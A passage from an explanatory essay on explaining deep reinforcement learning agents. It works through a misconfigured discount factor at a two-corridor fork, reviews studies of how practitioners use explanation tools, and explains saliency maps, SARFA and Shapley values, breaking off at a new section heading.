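# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents: what explanation techniques cost developers and whether they help

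## What is there to explain about an agent that learns by reinforcement?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Such agents have beaten human players at Go and many video games, and researchers have trained others to control robots, simulated cars and high-altitude balloons. In most current systems a neural network picks the actions, and a person cannot tell by looking at the network why it picks one action rather than another. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), a branch of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), is the field that tries to explain these choices. It has grown quickly, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement, as *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement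 Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes, but most tests of explanation techniques have used agents that play games, drive simulated cars or control machines.

To judge whether this work helps the people who build agents, we need to know what an explanation of an agent would explain.

### The loop and the return

At each step, an agent receives an observation of its situation and takes an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and a new observation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot gets a reward of +1 for each can and -3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn an observation into an action. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

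More reward over what period, though? An action that pays now may close off something better later. So the agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less. In the notation of Gao's *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1* (2021), slightly shortened, R₀ is the reward attached to the present situation, R₁ the reward attached to the next one, and so on:

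return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and when it is close to 1, distant rewards count almost in full. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

The Q-value of an action is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can take the action with the highest Q-value.

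Suppose an agent stands at a fork between two corridors. Five steps down one of them lies a treasure worth 10. One step down the other lies a treasure worth 1. The agent cannot turn back, and taking either treasure ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). With a discount factor of 0.99 the large treasure is worth 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 9.51, and the small one 0.99, so the agent sets off for the large one. Now suppose the developer has set the discount factor to 0.3 by mistake. The large treasure is now worth 10 × 0.3⁵, about 0.024, and the small one 0.3. The agent takes the small one. The tipping point lies where 10γ⁵ equals γ, at a discount factor of about 0.56. (Sutton and Barto start discounting one step later, which scales both figures alike and leaves the choice as it was.)

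Nothing in this agent has broken. It maximises its return correctly, and the return is the wrong one.

### Why the weights do not give the answer

At the fork, a table with two entries could hold all the Q-values that matter. No table is large enough for a video game, where almost every screen is new, so a neural network estimates Q-values for new situations by generalising from those the agent has already met. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the design that later work followed, the deep Q-network or DQN. It takes in the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one Q-value for every available action. Most earlier successes had relied on features that people designed by hand. The DQN learned to choose joystick moves directly from raw pixels, which *Learning to Play* (2026) counts as a major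 achievement. This also makes the agent harder to explain, because hand-designed features at least have names.

The layer sizes that Mnih and colleagues report imply a network of about 680,000 weights, which is small by present standards. About 98 percent of the weights are in a single layer. Each weight is a number by which the network multiplies an intermediate result, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to represent a treasure or a wall. The discount factor of 0.3 affects every weight during training but appears nowhere in the finished network.

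Researchers who try to understand how a network works have to reverse-engineer it because networks and people use different representations, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues. They take the network apart, propose a role for each component and then check the proposal. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle say in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) that doing this neuron by neuron scales poorly to large models. They instead trained policy networks in a way that encouraged larger functional modules to form. In small grid worlds, they found separate modules for moving along different axes.

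A language model might be able to read a network's weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a model receives the weights as text and cannot run the network. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the exercise with Claude and includes policies trained by reinforcement learning for control tasks and Atari games. This research is about whether weights can be read as a program at all, and it is some way from being a routine debugging step.

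### Why an image classifier is easier

Some techniques for explaining image classifiers also work on deep reinforcement learning agents, since both are neural networks, but explaining an agent is a different task. *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) describes a classifier that could use a watermark to decide what a picture showed. Once a developer knows the classifier relies on the watermark, the diagnosis is nearly complete, because the correct label is known, all the evidence the network used is in one picture, and a watermark is plainly a bad reason for choosing a label.

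An agent's actions come with no correct labels to check them against. In Q-learning, the method behind the DQN, the network trains towards a target equal to the reward just received plus γ times its own highest value estimate for the next situation. Mnih and colleagues point out that these targets change as the weights change, whereas a classifier's labels are fixed before training starts. A developer who watches an agent pick up a treasure worth 1 will think it succeeded unless she knows about the other corridor.

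An agent may also choose an action because of something it expects much later. In Atari games, feedback on an action can arrive thousands of steps later, and highlighting parts of the current screen cannot show an event that has not happened yet. The Q-value takes future rewards into account but combines them into one number. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. At a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. These similar values don't show that flying up earns one large reward at the end, while flying down earns a series of small ones starting immediately.

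An agent's actions also determine what it observes next, and therefore what it learns from, whereas the pictures a classifier sees do not depend on its answers. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, if the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data. Similarly, an agent that began to favour the small treasure early in training may hardly ever have reached the large one. The reason it does not choose the large one would then lie in its training history, and examining its decision at the fork would not reveal it.

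### What would reveal the mistake?

A badly chosen discount factor is a realistic fault. In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) searched 2,787 posts and code-repository items for faults that developers of reinforcement learning agents had encountered, and a suboptimal discount factor is one of the 48 types they list. It is hard to find because other faults can produce exactly the same behaviour.

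Reward clipping could also make the agent take the small treasure. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 during training so that one learning rate would suit all their games, and they acknowledged that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. With the same clipping at the fork, both treasures would count as 1. Even with the correct discount factor of 0.99, the large treasure would be worth 0.95 and the small one 0.99, so the agent would take the small one. A lack of exploration could have the same result. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) describes a developer whose agent got stuck at a low level of reward while learning to balance a pole because it never tried random actions. An agent at the fork with the same fault might never find the large treasure. The network might also fail to distinguish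 the large treasure from the wall behind it.

So an explanation that shows only that the small treasure drove the decision is correct but doesn't help the developer find the fault, because it is consistent with all four. A list of the rewards the agent expects at each step might distinguish them. If the list for the long corridor shows 0.024 at the fifth step, and she knows the treasure is worth 10, she can work out that each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.3. Under clipping, the same entry would be 0.95. If the agent had never found the treasure, the entry would probably be close to zero or arbitrary.

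A developer could also tell the two agents apart by watching how they behave in many situations. If the large treasure is two steps away instead of five, the agent with the discount factor of 0.3 goes for it, because it is worth 10 × 0.3², or 0.9, and the small treasure is worth 0.3. The agent with clipped rewards still takes the nearer one, at 0.99 against 0.98. At three steps, both agents take the small treasure again. A developer who saw an agent take the large treasure at two steps but not at three would have good reason to suspect the discount factor.

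A developer who thinks of opening the configuration file will find the 0.3 in seconds without an explanation, so an explanation can help only by making her think of looking there sooner.

### The kinds of explanation on offer

Researchers have tried many forms of explanation. The main families are:

- Saliency maps, images that mark the parts of an observation that most influenced an action.
- Shapley values, which give each feature its share of an output, averaged over all orders of revealing the features.
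- Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise, or what another action would have led to.
- Reward decomposition, which splits the expected return into parts, one for each source of reward.
- Policy summaries, short selections of clips or states that show how an agent generally behaves.
- Training-data methods, which trace behaviour back to the experiences that shaped it.
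- Explanations in words, which fill in a template or generate free text.
- Readable policies, such as small decision trees or short programs, which a person can follow directly.

There is no agreed way to sort these, as Saulières notes, and each survey proposes its own, but two distinctions recur. The first is between local explanations, which account for one action in one situation, and global explanations, which account for the whole policy. Saulières adds explanations of a particular sequence of actions, which fall in between. The list of expected rewards at the fork is local. The finding that the agent ignores a large treasure more than two steps away is global, and a developer could study a single decision for a long time without discovering it.

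The other distinction is between post hoc explanations, which come after training and leave the agent unchanged, and readable policies, which need no separate explanation because their form shows how they decide. Some techniques train a decision tree to imitate a finished network. The tree is a readable policy if the developer deploys it, but a post hoc explanation if she keeps the network and consults the tree to understand it. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) caution in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that in the second case she is reading an approximation, not the original policy.

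### Faithful to the agent, useful to whom?

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what drives the agent's behaviour. Bekkemoen finds that the literature doesn't clearly distinguish it from "fidelity". Researchers can often measure faithfulness without human participants. A common test, which Cheng and colleagues describe, is to remove or disturb whatever the explanation marked as important and see whether the agent's performance drops. Usefulness is how much better a person or program performs a task with the explanation than without it.

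A faithful explanation isn't necessarily useful, or vice versa. A printout of all 680,000 weights would be perfectly faithful but useless. Conversely, "it always takes the nearest treasure" misdescribes the agent with the discount factor of 0.3, but would help a person predict that agent correctly at most forks where the large treasure is far away. Milani and colleagues worry about explanations that are plausible but not valid, because these may raise people's trust without justifying it.

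Whether people like an explanation is a third question, and it is easily confused with whether the explanation is useful. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that XRL studies seldom test explanations on people, and that those that do commonly ask for ratings of understanding or confidence, which record opinions. Gyevnar and Towers would prefer researchers to measure what people do, such as whether they can predict the agent's next action or identify its goal. The choice of participants also matters. Bekkemoen distinguishes tests in which recruits perform a simplified task from tests in which the intended users perform the real one. The second kind is the most accurate and the most expensive.

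Developers, end users and regulators need different things from an explanation. A developer wants to find and repair a fault, so an explanation has to lead her to something she can change, such as the discount factor of 0.3. An end user who works alongside the agent can't change the discount factor and has little reason to care about it. He needs to know when to rely on the agent and when to overrule it, and "it will pass up a large reward that is more than two steps away" might be all he requires. A regulator has to establish whether the agent behaves acceptably across the situations it will meet, and whether someone can account for a decision that went wrong. The law may also require explanations, since Bekkemoen reads the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as giving individuals a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Gyevnar and Towers argue that trying to satisfy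 every audience at once is counterproductive, because an explanation built for debugging will not help an end user decide how far to trust the agent. A good result with one audience is therefore weak evidence about another, and a study in which students watch an agent play a video game may provide little evidence about whether a developer would have found the 0.3.

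## How much do practitioners use explanation techniques?

An explanation technique can help the developer whose discount factor is wrong only if she uses it. Most of the evidence on how often developers use these techniques comes from other kinds of machine learning, mainly models that classify or predict, and may not apply to agents.

### Engineers were the main users in 2020

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people in about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Roughly twenty were data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools but who had problems they hoped explanations would solve. Most struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Others wanted to know how drifting data would affect a model after release, or needed reasons to give to customers and auditors. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring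 and explaining models, led these interviews and so had an interest in hearing about unmet needs. Even so, the answers suggest that these teams did not understand their models well enough to do without explanations.

The other thirty or so interviewees described how their organisations had used explanations. The main users were the engineers who built the models, and the main technique was feature importance (also called feature attribution), which scores each input's influence on the output, using methods such as saliency maps and Shapley values. Of the eight deployed uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, six relied on feature importance. Five of the eight were for engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Engineers mostly used explanations as a sanity check before release, looking for places where an explanation conflicted with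 their own intuition or an expert's. Organisations hesitated to show explanations to end users, partly because of these conflicts and partly because some explanations took too long to compute on demand or risked exposing private data.

Nobody reported deploying an explanation of a whole model, although some interviewees studied such explanations in research. Bhatt and colleagues had chosen to study explanations of single predictions, so they were less likely to hear about other kinds. A lack of whole-model explanations would be worrying for reinforcement learning, where some faults show up only across many situations, as with the agent that ignores a large treasure more than two steps away. Most of the organisations in this second group also belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field, and may have been keener on explanations than the average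 company. The interviews show what early adopters did with explanations, but not what share of developers used them.

### Many new methods, few tests on people

Researchers have kept inventing techniques since then. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has done so without first settling what the techniques are for, and that explanations therefore rarely influence real work. They support this with an analysis of papers and a survey of people who have used explanations.

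Researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. It classified 77 percent of the papers as mainly proposing a new method. Only 11 percent included a study with human users, and the same share formally defined what they meant by an explanation or an interpretable model. About five times as many papers, 56 percent, claimed to test faithfulness, which is whether an explanation is correct, as included a user study.

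However, 76 percent of the papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete practical benefit, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. On these numbers, at least 65 percent claimed a benefit without running a user study. Some of those benefits may be real, but when a researcher finds a bug with her own method, it doesn't follow that anyone else would have found it.

A language model read the 617 papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand, agreeing with 88 percent of them. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70 to 96 percent. An error rate of 12 percent would still leave the 77 percent figure a majority, but it could badly distort a figure as low as 11 percent. The model also recorded only what the papers claimed. Human-computer interaction researchers publish more user studies, but mostly at conferences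 that the analysis left out.

### Thirty-four people who had used explanations

The survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used a post hoc explanation method. Feature attribution was again the most popular kind, used by 24 of them. Most research is no longer about feature attribution, which accounted for only 18 percent of the 617 papers, compared with 31 percent for methods that look for human concepts inside a network.

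Respondents, who could give more than one reason, mostly chose their method for convenience. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and 10 said it had rigorous research behind it.

They also had trouble after choosing a technique. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 15 found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. Thirteen had difficulty fitting explanations into their workflow, and ten lacked the computing resources or data. Only four said they could not find an easy off-the-shelf implementation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of them assumed so because the explanations matched their expectations. This is a poor way to use explanations for debugging, because a developer who accepts only the explanations she expects will not discover that her expectations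 were wrong.

Yet most respondents said that the method had helped with their goals, 15 of them significantly, 11 moderately and five slightly. One said that it hadn't helped at all, and two answered that the question did not apply. These answers seem to conflict with the claim that explanations rarely influence real work. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that people got these benefits through informal use and could get more with better foundations. That may be true, but the survey does not test it.

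Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, which is a good reason to discount the reported satisfaction. Suppose that 100 people try a method and half find it helpful. If 40 percent of the satisfied half and 10 percent of the others answer a survey, 20 of the 25 respondents (80 percent) will be satisfied. These invented numbers show how a method that helps half its users could produce a result close to the survey's 26 out of 34. The survey also excluded anyone who had never used an explanation method, and its respondents were mostly academics, with only six from industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations that they had misunderstood.

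Another nine respondents had used only models that are readable by design, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left them out of the main results. Seven said their method had helped significantly, two said it had helped moderately, and none reported a shortage of computing resources or data. Nine people are too few to show that readable models are better, and these respondents may have had easier problems.

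### What interviews add

Interviews give people more room to describe what they do than surveys with fixed answers. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 machine learning practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Interviewees most often mentioned SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a single input. Several used neither regularly. A table of their answers lists "no standard practices" for eight of the 14, although two of those eight mentioned Shapley values elsewhere in the interview.

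The most common complaint, made by ten of the 14 interviewees, was that models were difficult to explain to non-technical people. Seven complained that there was no standard approach, so they had to decide case by case or write their own tools. Only three mentioned limited resources as a challenge. When asked about trade-offs, however, six said explanations used computing time, reduced speed or took development effort, and seven said making a model explainable could make it less accurate. Nine worried about security and privacy. One of them gave the example of car insurance, where a detailed account of why a claim looked fraudulent could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection.

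Of these studies, this one comes closest to sampling ordinary practitioners, because Habiba and colleagues required two years of experience with AI projects but did not require experience with explanations. However, they found their interviewees through personal contacts and referrals, and 14 people are too few to estimate how common the use of explanation techniques is across the profession.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues contacted 94 experts on language-processing systems and interviewed 15, recruiting people for their experience with explanations. Ten of the 15 came from industry by one count in the paper and nine by another. All 15 had used SHAP or LIME, but eleven said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. They complained of slow computation, high memory use, poorly maintained software and the lack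 of an agreed way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Some also found their usual methods infeasible with large language models.

The 11 of 15 people who were dissatisfied and the 26 of 34 who found explanations helpful were answering different questions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A method can help moderately and still fall short of what a project needs. Someone who has only SHAP may well keep using it despite being dissatisfied, so low satisfaction doesn't necessarily lead to low use.

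### Signs of growth

The studies described so far all rely on what people say about their work. *Exploring the black box* (Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) instead examines 999 questions about explainable AI that developers posted on three Stack Exchange forums, including Stack Overflow, where programmers ask each other for help. The first questions date from late 2015, and they became much more frequent from 2019. Of the questions tagged with an explanation package, 67 percent were about SHAP and 15 percent about LIME.

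Sayyadnejad and colleagues sorted a sample of the questions by hand, and troubleshooting was the largest category, at 38 percent. Many of the others were mundane, and the largest single subtopic was how to change the look of a plot, such as its colours or label size. About 73 percent of the 999 questions had no accepted answer, and accepted answers typically took about 20 hours. In an earlier study of machine learning questions generally, the figures were 61 percent and about four hours. Some questions without an accepted answer may still have been solved, because askers can forget to accept one. But the comparison suggests that developers who get stuck with an explanation package will find less help than they are used to.

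The same study contains the most direct measure of use in this research. Sayyadnejad and colleagues searched a very large archive of public code for projects that import the packages they had studied, and found 17,932 after removing copies. The number of new projects began to rise quickly in 2018. The total probably overstates the use of explanations, because the packages include Yellowbrick, which draws many kinds of diagnostic chart, and AIF360, which detects and reduces bias. The count also treats student exercises and widely used products equally, and leaves out code that companies keep private. To calculate a rate of adoption, we would need to know the total number of machine learning projects.

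Interview studies suggest the same. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. In the studies from before 2022, practitioners had seldom used toolkits for fairness or interpretability, and researchers often had to introduce the tools to them. In studies since 2023, many participants already used such tools and adapted them to their own needs. Explanation work that individuals had once improvised had become more routine, with formal requirements and internal audits.

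These studies questioned different people in different years, so some of the apparent growth could come from a change in who took part. Interviewees who used the tools became easier to find as companies created specialist jobs in responsible AI. The code archive does not have this weakness and also shows growth, so I think use has risen in machine learning generally.

Practitioners who use explanation techniques do not always use them well. Deng and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted the plots from interpretability tools too much and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in a model. Studies from 2023 to 2025 reported similar mistakes. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training for responsible AI work, and more than 120 found that companies gave it low priority. These figures cover fairness, privacy and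 other concerns as well as explanations, so they do not show how often each problem affects explanations.

### Can there be growth and a gap at once?

Deng and colleagues cite Habiba and colleagues as evidence of growth, because the German practitioners were adapting SHAP and LIME to the people they had to inform. Habiba and colleagues themselves emphasise how few of the published techniques anyone used, and conclude that industry has no standard way of meeting the need for explanations. Both readings of the same 14 interviews are reasonable, because practitioners use explanations a lot compared with 2019 but very little compared with what researchers have published. Even if use of SHAP doubled, the gap between published and used techniques would hardly change. If 77 percent of 617 papers from six conferences proposed a new method, that makes about 475 new methods, while Dhaini and colleagues'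 experts all relied on one or other of two techniques from 2016 and 2017.

The gap may not be a bad thing, since nobody needs 475 methods and developers in any field ignore most of what researchers propose. The more troubling findings are that people choose a method for convenience and then do not know how to check its explanations.

The share of developers who use no explanations at all is unknown. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed users, Dhaini and colleagues interviewed experts, and people who ask for help with SHAP on a forum have at least tried to install it. Bhatt and colleagues also talked to non-users, but they deliberately recruited them, so the proportion in their sample doesn't show how common non-users are.

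### Ten developers who explain their agents

There is much less evidence about reinforcement learning. For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) held half-hour interviews with ten practitioners who frequently used XRL methods. The practitioners worked on recommender systems, game-playing agents, a wind farm, autonomous driving and reinforcement learning research.

The interviewees had three goals. The first was to detect abnormal behaviour. When an agent does something surprising, a developer often can't tell whether it has made a mistake or found a clever move, and the interviewees hoped to find out by checking whether there was a convincing reason for the action. The second was to find the limitations of their algorithms so that they could improve them. The third was to help end users decide when to trust an agent. If a self-driving car doesn't slow down while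 a pedestrian crosses the road, the person in the driver's seat needs to know whether the car has calculated that it will miss the pedestrian or has failed to account for him.

Two interviewees described explanations that led to a fix. One worked on a self-driving car that often hit other cars in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the agent was treating them as intersections and could not find the traffic lights, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. The other interviewee had added a saliency map to an agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game. The map showed that the agent was attending to useless background, and the developer suspected a misleading intrinsic reward (an extra reward added to guide learning). Changing the algorithm solved the problem.

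The StarCraft case resembles the search for the wrong discount factor. The map showed where the agent was looking, but the developer had to guess that a reward was the cause and then test that guess. We also don't know what either developer would have done without an explanation. The driving team already knew that the crashes happened in roundabouts, and might have built a roundabout module anyway.

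The interviewees had complaints too, which Wu and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- Some explanations were too simple. One developer had trained a decision tree to imitate an agent, and it often reported only that a unit attacked because it saw an enemy. When the agent did something sophisticated, the tree's explanation was plainly wrong.
- Some worked only in certain situations. One method was fine on the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* but not in all the other games. It depended on describing each situation with yes-or-no features.
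- Some credited the agent with reasoning that it probably couldn't do. One system claimed that a car had sped up because a traffic light was about to turn green and might not stay green for long. The developer suspected that the car was just going downhill. Systems of this kind had learned from explanations that human observers wrote, so they could produce a plausible human reason whether or not it was the agent's.
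- Some were hard to understand. One developer had to explain how saliency maps worked every time he or she showed them to end users, who even then could not easily see how the highlighted parts led to the decision.

Each of the ten interviewees appears under exactly one of these complaints, including the two who described successful repairs. As with the language-processing experts, people kept using methods they found inadequate. The sorting warrants some caution because Wu and colleagues then presented their own system, LangXRL, which they had designed to avoid these four faults and tested with 14 participants.

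A more serious limitation of the study is that all ten participants already used XRL methods often, so we can't learn from it how many reinforcement learning developers don't use them, or why. It excluded developers who had never heard of XRL, who tried a saliency map once and gave up, or who found it quicker to watch replays. We would need to ask these developers to find out whether the time and effort XRL takes keeps people from using it.

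### No count for reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues state that developers frequently use XRL tools, but neither they nor the other studies described here give a usage figure for reinforcement learning. The ten interviews are evidence that people have used explanations on industrial problems such as wind farms and recommender systems, but the companies are unnamed and there is no way to tell how typical these teams were.

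Sayyadnejad and colleagues provide indirect evidence about usage. They searched GitHub for popular explanation software and listed the 35 tools with the most stars. The list includes packages for text, images, tables and networks of linked data, but none specifically for reinforcement learning agents. They used general search terms such as "explainable AI", so they could have missed a package that its makers described differently. A developer can also apply SHAP or a saliency method to an agent's network without a special package. Still, most respondents in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey chose a method because it was easy to implement and well documented, and a reinforcement learning developer with the same priorities would find little on this list designed for her work.

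A better measure would be fairly easy to get. Someone could search the same code archive for projects that import a reinforcement learning library and calculate what fraction also import an explanation package. This would miss developers who write their own explanation code and would not show whether anyone looked at the results, but it would give a first estimate of what share of developers try explanation techniques.

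## How do methods that explain an already trained agent work?

A developer whose agent takes the small treasure has many techniques available, but few address her kind of fault directly. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the papers by what each one explains. It counted 192 papers on explaining a whole policy, 105 on explaining a single action, and only three on explaining what the agent is optimising, the category that would include a wrong discount factor. She will probably have to infer the fault from an explanation of something else.

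The methods also differ in the access they need. Some only run the network on altered observations, while others need access to its inner layers, a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, or records of the agent's training. In the worked examples below, the agent is at the fork and its discount factor is 0.3. Its Q-values are 0.3 for the small treasure and 0.024 for the large one.

### Blurring the picture

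Perturbation saliency measures how much an agent's output changes when part of its observation becomes harder to see. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) use agents that receive the game screen as an 80-by-80 grey image. They blur a small round patch of the current screen and run the network again. To score the patch, they square the change in the network's raw score for each action, add up the squares and halve the total. They repeat this at five-pixel intervals across the screen, which takes 256 blurred screens for every decision. They then enlarge the grid of patch scores and lay it over the screen in blue. A second map, in red, shows how much blurring each patch changes the agent's estimate of its future return.

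The method blurs the patch because a plain grey square would add edges that the network might react to. It alters only the latest screen, so the map leaves out anything the agent remembers from earlier ones. It requires only running the network and reading its outputs, without access to the weights, a simulator or training data.

One of their agents played Pong and often won with a shot that its computer opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues first thought that the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But the map showed that, as the ball approached, the agent was responding to little except its own paddle. The map showed only where on the screen the agent was responding, so the researchers had to infer why. They concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

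The agent at the fork is a DQN, so its Q-values can replace the action scores. Suppose that blurring a treasure has the same effect on the network's output as removing it. Blurring the small treasure lowers one Q-value from 0.3 to 0, for a score of 0.045. Blurring the large one lowers the other from 0.024 to 0, for a score of 0.0003. The small treasure would be about 150 times as bright on the map, and the large one would look like part of the wall.

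The dark large treasure is modest evidence against clipped rewards, because with clipping the scores would be 0.49 and 0.45 and both treasures would light up. But she would see the same dark patch if the agent had never found the large treasure or could not tell it from the wall. The map also gives her no reason to suspect the discount factor.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that such maps highlight too much. In their main example, a chess program moves a bishop to trap the opponent's rook and queen. Taking its own queen off the board lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods mark that queen as important although it has no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different move more attractive, so earlier methods mark the pawn too. The refinement that Puri and colleagues propose, SARFA, tries to filter out both:

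1. It turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and measures how far the chosen action's share falls when a feature disappears. Call this fall Δp. It is small for the queen, whose removal affects all moves alike.
2. It measures how much the other actions' shares change relative to each other, using a standard distance between distributions, the KL divergence D. It converts this to K = 1/(1 + D), which is close to 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and close to 0 when they do not. K is low for the pawn.
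3. The feature's saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

SARFA needs only the Q-values, so it also works on programs that did not learn by reinforcement.

At the fork, however, SARFA would be less informative than the cruder map. The agent has only one other action there, so K is always 1 and the score depends only on Δp. Blurring the small treasure lowers the chosen action's share from 0.57 to 0.49. Blurring the large one raises it slightly, so the large treasure gets no highlight. With clipped rewards, blurring the large treasure would raise the share from 0.51 to 0.73, so it would again get no highlight, and the two faults would produce the same picture. SARFA highlights features that support the chosen action, and the large treasure is a reason against it. SARFA therefore leaves out the features a developer is asking about when she wants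 to know why her agent ignored something.

### Sharing out the credit

Hiding one feature at a time can mislead when two features carry the same information. If either of two signs is enough for a car to choose the correct turn, hiding one doesn't change the turn, so both look unimportant. Shapley values avoid this by hiding features in every possible combination.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payoff among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates them with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has two, and a vote needs a majority. If the parties join a coalition one by one, the second to join always turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley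 value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

In general, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i. Here n is the number of features, |C| is the number in the set, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of C come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to C. The values for all the features add up to the difference between the output when every feature is known and the output when none are.

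To apply this to an agent, someone has to decide what the agent would do with a feature missing. Beechey and colleagues take all the situations the agent visits that match the known features and average its action probabilities over them. Someone also has to decide which output to explain, and they distinguish three:

- The probability of the chosen action, which explains the agent's behaviour.
- The return the agent achieves, which explains its performance. Here the agent acts on partial information in the situation under study and normally everywhere else.
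- An estimate of that return, made by the agent or an observer.

These questions can have quite different answers. In one of their examples, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign points right and says ten miles. The sign contributes to the car's turning right but not to the return, because the road to the left is just as short. It lowers the estimated return, because ten miles is further than the car usually has left to go. Their earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), had already shown that Shapley values computed on a value estimate explain neither behaviour nor performance. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so its estimate is the same in every position. Every square therefore gets zero credit, including the two squares with the opponent's marks that the player must block to avoid losing.

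Suppose the agent meets many forks. Each treasure is present at half of them, independently of the other, and the agent picks a corridor at random when both are empty. At a fork with both treasures, the Shapley values are as follows.

| What is explained | Small treasure | Large treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the short corridor | +0.44 | −0.06 |
| Value of the treasure collected | −3.94 | +0.56 |
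| The agent's own estimate of its return | +0.14 | +0.003 |

The first row only confirms that the small treasure drove the choice. The second should alarm the developer, because it means the agent would do better on average if it couldn't see the small treasure. She would get this warning only if she counted the treasures at full value. With the agent's own discount factor of 0.3, the small treasure's contribution to the return is positive.

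An agent with clipped rewards would make the same choices at all these forks, so its first two rows would match this agent's. Only the third row distinguishes the two faults. With clipping, the large treasure would contribute 0.12 to the estimate, nearly as much as the small one, but here it contributes almost nothing. The choice of question therefore matters a lot, and the most natural-sounding one, why the agent took this action, is the least helpful of the three.

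Exact Shapley values are practical only for small problems, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. A four-by-four Minesweeper board has 16 features and 65,536 combinations, and Beechey and colleagues treat it as about the limit. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train two extra networks to approximate the values. The first receives observations with random features masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Because the masked features are missing from its input, its best prediction is the average over them, which is the v(C) in the formula. The second takes a complete observation and outputs a value for every feature at once. It is trained to make the values in random groups of features add up to the change that the first network predicts for each group. Both networks learn from the policy's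 outputs and observations from its play. To explain performance, the developer also has to estimate the returns of an agent with features hidden, which may require new runs in a simulator.

### Changing the scene or the action

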